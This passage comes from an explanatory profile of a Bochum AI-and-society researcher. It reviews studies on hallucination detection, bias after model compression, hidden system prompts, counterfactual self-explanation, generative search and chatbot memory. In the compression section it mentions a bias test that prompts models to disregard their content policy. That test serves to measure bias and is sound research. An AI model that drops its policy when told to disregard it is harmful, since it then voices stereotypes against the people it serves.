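They then trained a small neural network on each signal to predict whether the answer would be a hallucination, using 80% of the questions for training and 20% for testing. Three of the networks had a single hidden layer of 256 units. The one for Integrated Gradients was recurrent because questions vary in length.

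The researchers measured the detector's success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. These are the results for Falcon-40B, the most accurate of the models overall:

| Questions | Correct answers | Token probabilities | Integrated Gradients | Self-attention | Fully connected |
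|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 67% | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Capitals | 45% | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Founders | 33% | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Birthplaces | 6% | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| All four sets | – | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The last two signals were the most useful, while Integrated Gradients was no better than chance for this model. Most answers began with a line break, so the detectors were not simply recognising a telling first word. They also beat two versions of SelfCheckGPT, which scored between 0.43 and 0.58. SelfCheckGPT asks a model the same question repeatedly and looks for inconsistent answers.

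The 0.82 in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because Falcon-40B was wrong about 94% of birthplaces but only 33% of trivia questions. A detector given only the set each question came from would score about 0.77 on the combined data. The scores within each set are better evidence. They mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.81, which is well above chance but too low to rely on for any single answer.

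Snyder and colleagues presented the work as a test of which signals are promising rather than an attempt to build the best possible detector. They studied only questions whose answer is a single fact, and their method requires access to a model's internals, which companies often don't share.

### What later research found

The finding that a model's errors can be predicted before it answers has held up for factual questions. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used an even simpler detector. They averaged a model's internal states over questions it went on to answer correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and scored new questions by their position along the line between the two averages. For Llama 3.3 70B, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.826 on TriviaQA and 0.880 on questions about cities, but it failed on maths word problems (0.499).

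Part of this signal may reflect how difficult the question is. For five of the six models in that study, a predictor that saw only the question's text did better on TriviaQA than the one using internal states. The text-only predictor did worse on most of the other factual questions, so the internal states seem to add some information.

Some newer studies report much higher scores. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, reached 0.952 with ordinary logistic regression, and none of twelve more elaborate designs did better. But their models were given ready-made true and false answers, which may differ in wording as well as in truth. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) scored 0.98 on HaluEval, a benchmark that Lee and colleagues also drew on, by comparing the answers' wording without using a language model. The experiments by Snyder and colleagues avoid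 this problem because the models wrote their own answers.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also tested 22 detectors on benchmarks where models had answered freely. On one, detectors trained on internal states scored up to 0.91. On another, RAGTruth, where models work from supplied documents, all 22 performed close to chance.

Detectors also transfer poorly to new kinds of task. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that the detectors' performance was nearly random outside their training data. On RAGTruth as a whole, a rule that flagged every answer to one type of task scored 0.71, almost as high as the leading detector. The same effect inflates the combined score for Falcon-40B.

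It is less clear whether internal states are better for detection than a model's output probabilities. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) found that the probabilities worked better in five of seven models, all but the two smallest, which is the reverse of the 2024 result. One possible reason is that they used the probabilities of the whole answer, while Snyder and colleagues used only those for the first token. However, Snyder and colleagues saw no meaningful gain when they tried averaging over all tokens in early experiments. Roy and colleagues also tried to correct errors by shifting the internal states in the direction their detector had identified, but this fixed no wrong answers.

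Internal states may be most useful when a model is confidently wrong. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) asked three models questions about company accounts and kept the answers that stayed the same in eight further attempts. On these answers, detectors using internal states scored 0.68 to 0.77, against 0.55 to 0.63 for the best output-based signal. Most of this advantage remained when the detectors read the states before the model answered. But a network with random weights scored about 0.63 in a pilot, so the lower scores are only a modest improvement. Wang suggests using the detector to choose which answers people should check. For one model, reviewing the 20% of answers it ranked riskiest would catch 45% of all errors, compared with 20% for a random selection.

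## What does he study and argue at Ruhr University Bochum?

Zafar holds the chair of AI and Society at Ruhr University Bochum, which the university announced in 2024 as Computing and Society. He also works at RC Trust and is a principal investigator at CASA, a large computer-security research cluster in Bochum. He told the university that he returned to academia after five and a half years in industry because he wanted to mentor and support young people. He said good teachers had changed his life, and he felt it was his turn to give back.

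On its *AISOC Team* page, his group at Ruhr University Bochum asks how an LLM's understanding of the world differs from a person's, how far people should trust AI despite its biases, hallucinations and poor explanations, and what developers give up when they make models cheaper to run.

### Cheaper models, different biases

An LLM contains billions of learned numbers, called weights. At 16 bits each, 8 billion weights take up about 16 gigabytes, which is too much for many home computers. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits each, the same weights take up about 4 gigabytes. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero. Developers usually check that the reduced model still does well on standard tests. Kirsten, Habernal and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Inference Acceleration on Bias of LLMs*, checked whether the model's biases stay the same.

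They applied five such techniques to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and measured bias in six ways. One measure, DiscrimEval, consists of 70 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The researchers put each decision to the model for 135 combinations of age, gender and race and recorded the probability of a "yes". The score is the gap between the most and least favoured combinations, averaged over the 70 decisions. Because only the sensitive attributes change, it measures the degree of disparate treatment. Another measure is how often a model agrees with stereotypes when prompted to disregard its content policy.

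The table shows both measures for two of the techniques. AWQ is a form of 4-bit quantization that accounts for how the model uses its weights. Structured pruning sets at least two of every four neighbouring weights to zero.

| Model | Decision gap: original | AWQ | Pruned | Agrees with stereotypes: original | AWQ | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 22% | 18% | 22% |
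| Mistral | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 21% | 94% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 10% | 0% | 0% |

AWQ more than doubled the decision gap in two models and hardly changed it in the third. It made Mistral agree with nearly every stereotype but made both Llama models agree less often. A developer therefore can't assume that a technique that was harmless in one model will be harmless in another. Results also depend on the test. No technique moved any model's score by more than five points on sentence pairs like those fmeval uses, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the change in Mistral.

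Pruning seems to be the fairest option in the table, but that is partly because it damaged the models, and gibberish doesn't favour anyone. The pruned models sometimes produced repetitive nonsense, and the share of words in Llama 3.1's output that weren't in a dictionary rose from 11% to 25%. Kirsten and colleagues found that the most stable technique was to quantize only the model's temporary store of calculations about the text so far, not its weights. At 4 bits, this cut the decision gap to 0.08 in both Llama models. But when they also quantized Llama 3.1's weights, the gap went back up to 0.20.

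The study covers only the smallest versions of three models that are now several generations old, and only techniques that need no retraining. The decision gap also depends on the two most extreme of 135 combinations, so it would grow even if compression made a model's answers more erratic without biasing them against any particular group.

### Hidden instructions

Companies can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, by writing a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that takes precedence over it. The model's developer writes one, and a company that builds an app on the model can add another. Usually neither company sees all of the other's instructions, and the user sees none of them. Some of these instructions describe the user, for example as a student or a doctor.

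In *Position is Power* (2025), Neumann, Zafar and colleagues examined what happens when the system prompt, rather than the user, states the user's identity. They tested one large and one small model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 50 identities based on the categories that EU data-protection law specially protects, such as religion and political opinion. Each model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for each of the 50 audiences, and a separate program scored how negative the text was. For each group described, the researchers calculated the difference between the highest and lowest scores across audiences. They then compared the average difference when the system prompt stated the user's identity with the average when the user stated it.

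| Company | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |

A positive number means that descriptions varied more with the audience when the identity was in the system prompt. The number was positive for five of the six models, and the effect was larger in each company's larger model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as defenders of economic inequality when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, and as lacking courage when it identified the user as a nationalist. When the same users identified themselves in their own messages, both got a neutral description of people in the political middle.

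In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as deciding who should get an organ transplant. The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. In the transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, B, C, D when the user said they were Black, and A, C, B, D when this information was in the system prompt instead. Five of the six pairs kept their order and one was reversed, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The model also switched to an imitation of Black American speech. In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, stating the identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from those given with no identity than stating it in the user's message did, though the difference was often small.

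Despite the paper's title, the experiment does not isolate the effect of position. The system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message only stated the identity, so some of the effect probably comes from the extra instruction. Neumann and colleagues concluded that auditors should examine system prompts along with training data and outputs, which is sound advice either way because a single hidden sentence clearly changed what the models wrote.

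### Can a model explain its own answers?

A user who suspects a hidden influence might ask the model to explain its answer. One useful kind of explanation is a counterfactual, which describes what would have to be different for the answer to change. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that a higher income would have been enough for approval. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested whether LLMs can explain their own answers this way.

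In one example, Llama 70B correctly worked out that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. The researchers asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. It changed the first quantity from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When they gave it the revised problem as a new question, it answered 26. The explanation was invalid because the model's new answer didn't match the target of 25.

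The researchers ran this procedure on seven open models with 7 to 70 billion weights and on six datasets. When judging whether a film review was positive, six of the models produced valid explanations 84% to 99% of the time, and the seventh did so 42% of the time. Results varied far more when the models predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Gemma 27B's explanations were valid every time, and Llama 8B's only 6% of the time. On school maths problems, no model produced valid explanations more than 13% of the time.

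The maths result is weaker evidence about self-explanation than it seems. The models had to answer without writing out any working, so many failures may just be arithmetic errors. Validity on these problems rose sharply when the earlier conversation stayed in the context, from 0% to 86% for Mistral 24B, but that conversation included the target number, so the model may simply have repeated it.

The paper's text reports that smaller models did better, but its results table mostly shows the opposite. With the basic prompt and no earlier conversation in the context, the larger model of each family did better in 12 of 18 comparisons and worse in 5. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also found that larger models give more faithful explanations of their own behaviour. It warns that asking the model to identify the key parts of the text before revising it made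 the explanations look more like a person's but match the model's behaviour less well. In the 2025 study, a similar prompt raised Mistral 24B from 0% to over 70% on maths but lowered Llama 70B from 90% to 47% on DiscrimEval.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues did not test the largest models or any closed ones, and they used only tasks with short answers that a program can check. A valid counterfactual is much harder to define for an essay or a web search.

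### Search engines that write the answer

As a doctoral student, Zafar studied search results that were ranked lists. In newer search engines, an LLM turns what it finds into a single text. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's ordinary results with five such systems on 4,706 queries about politics, science, shopping and other subjects. The five were Google's AI Overviews, Gemini, Perplexity's Sonar and two versions of GPT-4o, one that always searches and one that decides whether to search.

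On average, Sonar used 14 web pages per query, AI Overviews and Gemini used 9 each, and the version of GPT-4o that could choose whether to search used fewer than one. That version correctly named the capitals of 249 countries and territories without searching, while AI Overviews gave Atlanta as the capital of the country Georgia. But it did badly on news, reporting that the boxer Ricky Hatton was alive when people were searching for his cause of death.

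The researchers used an LLM to list the concepts that came up for each query, then counted how many each system mentioned. Ordinary results covered 78% of them, and the AI systems covered between 71% and 78%. On the queries where the systems agreed least, many of them vague or ambiguous, ordinary results covered 67%, compared with 55% for AI Overviews and 48% for the version of GPT-4o that could choose whether to search. The comparison slightly favours the AI systems, because the researchers counted only the titles and snippets of the ordinary results, not the full pages.

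The AI systems were also less stable. When the team repeated the queries after two months, the links overlapped by 45% for ordinary search and 18% for AI Overviews. This overlap is the number of shared links divided by the number of distinct links across both runs. For two lists of ten links, 45% means about six shared links and 18% means about three.

Some answers to yes-or-no questions changed within minutes. When asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, AI Overviews first answered no, which is correct, and five minutes later answered yes. With randomness set as low as each system allowed, between 9% and 27% of answers changed over five minutes. These figures rely on another LLM to classify the answers, and they include shifts between a definite answer and a mixed one. Ordinary search results tend to show such disagreement openly, and all ten supported the same answer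 for only 16% of the questions.

The first version of the study, which did not yet include Sonar, attracted a good deal of press. The group lists coverage by Ars Technica, Heise and the German television news programme Tagesschau. Curry (2025), in *AI Search Engines Favor ‘Less Popular’ Websites Over Top Google Results*, led with the obscurity of the sources, as did The Decoder's *AI chatbots use different sources than Google search*. The gap in popularity was small, however. Of the sites AI Overviews used, 34% were among the thousand most visited on the web, compared with 38% for ordinary search, although 53% were missing from Google's top ten results.

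The 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics accepted the paper for its Findings volume, according to RC Trust's *How Generative AI Is Changing Web Search* (2026). Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, a German state media regulator, also cites it in a study of chatbots, *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (2026). The paper's experiments used only English queries, sent from the US and Germany, and no follow-up questions.

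*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) examines the choice GPT-4o had to make, whether to use a tool such as search at all. A model attempts each task in three ways: without the tool, with the tool, and free to decide. If it scores 0.4 without the tool and 0.9 with it, for instance, it should have used the tool, and the third run shows whether it did.

### Memory and smaller languages

Chatbots draw on what they have stored about the user as well as on the web. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT accounts of 80 volunteers, who had used their right under EU law to get a copy of their data. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the memories without an explicit request. Personal data, as EU law defines it, appeared in 28%, and 52% recorded something psychological, such as a wish or a fear. The 28% is a rough figure because GPT-4o labelled the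 memories and agreed with human annotators on personal data only 74% of the time.

Zafar has also returned to hallucination detection, which he had worked on at Amazon. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested three detectors on four models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The models' accuracy fell sharply in languages with little training data, but the detectors' performance often fell several times less. A detector trained only on English did poorly in the other languages, though, so developers would still need some labelled examples in each one.

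The group's page also lists a 2026 paper on how LLMs can generalise from memorised facts. In December 2025, the team and Isabel Valera, Zafar's co-author from his doctoral years, helped organise a workshop on metacognition in generative AI.

### What he says in public

Zafar's best-known public argument is that AI learns discrimination from the past. "It's common knowledge that there was discrimination in the past," he told Ruhr University Bochum, adding that language models often reproduce it, sometimes in racist or sexual remarks and sometimes more subtly. In *Can We Trust AI?*, an episode of the podcast Nachgehackt, he discussed bias from design decisions as well as data. His group's results support this broader view. The original and compressed versions of Mistral learned from the same data, yet one agreed with 21% of the stereotypes and the other with 94%.

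He also believes that important research comes from cooperation between disciplines, and he values RC Trust for its diversity. The memory study, for example, took its categories for wishes, fears and beliefs from psychology. In the university's profile and on the group's page, he does not discuss catastrophic risk from AI or how governments should regulate it.

On its page, the group argues that a high score on a graduate-level maths benchmark rarely means that a model understands the concepts as well as a graduate student does. This claim would be out of date if it were about performance. In late 2026 AI systems proved several conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades, and proof-checking software confirmed the results. The systems could not have memorised those proofs, so the proofs are much stronger evidence of mathematical ability than any test score.

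Understanding is harder to judge because it involves abilities that people usually have together. A student who can solve the problem about the box of sweets can normally also change it so that the answer is 25. Llama 70B could solve the problem but couldn't change it this way, which is the kind of gap the group means. However, that model was far weaker than the systems now proving theorems, and it had to answer without writing out any steps. The group would have to repeat the test on current systems to show that the gap remains.
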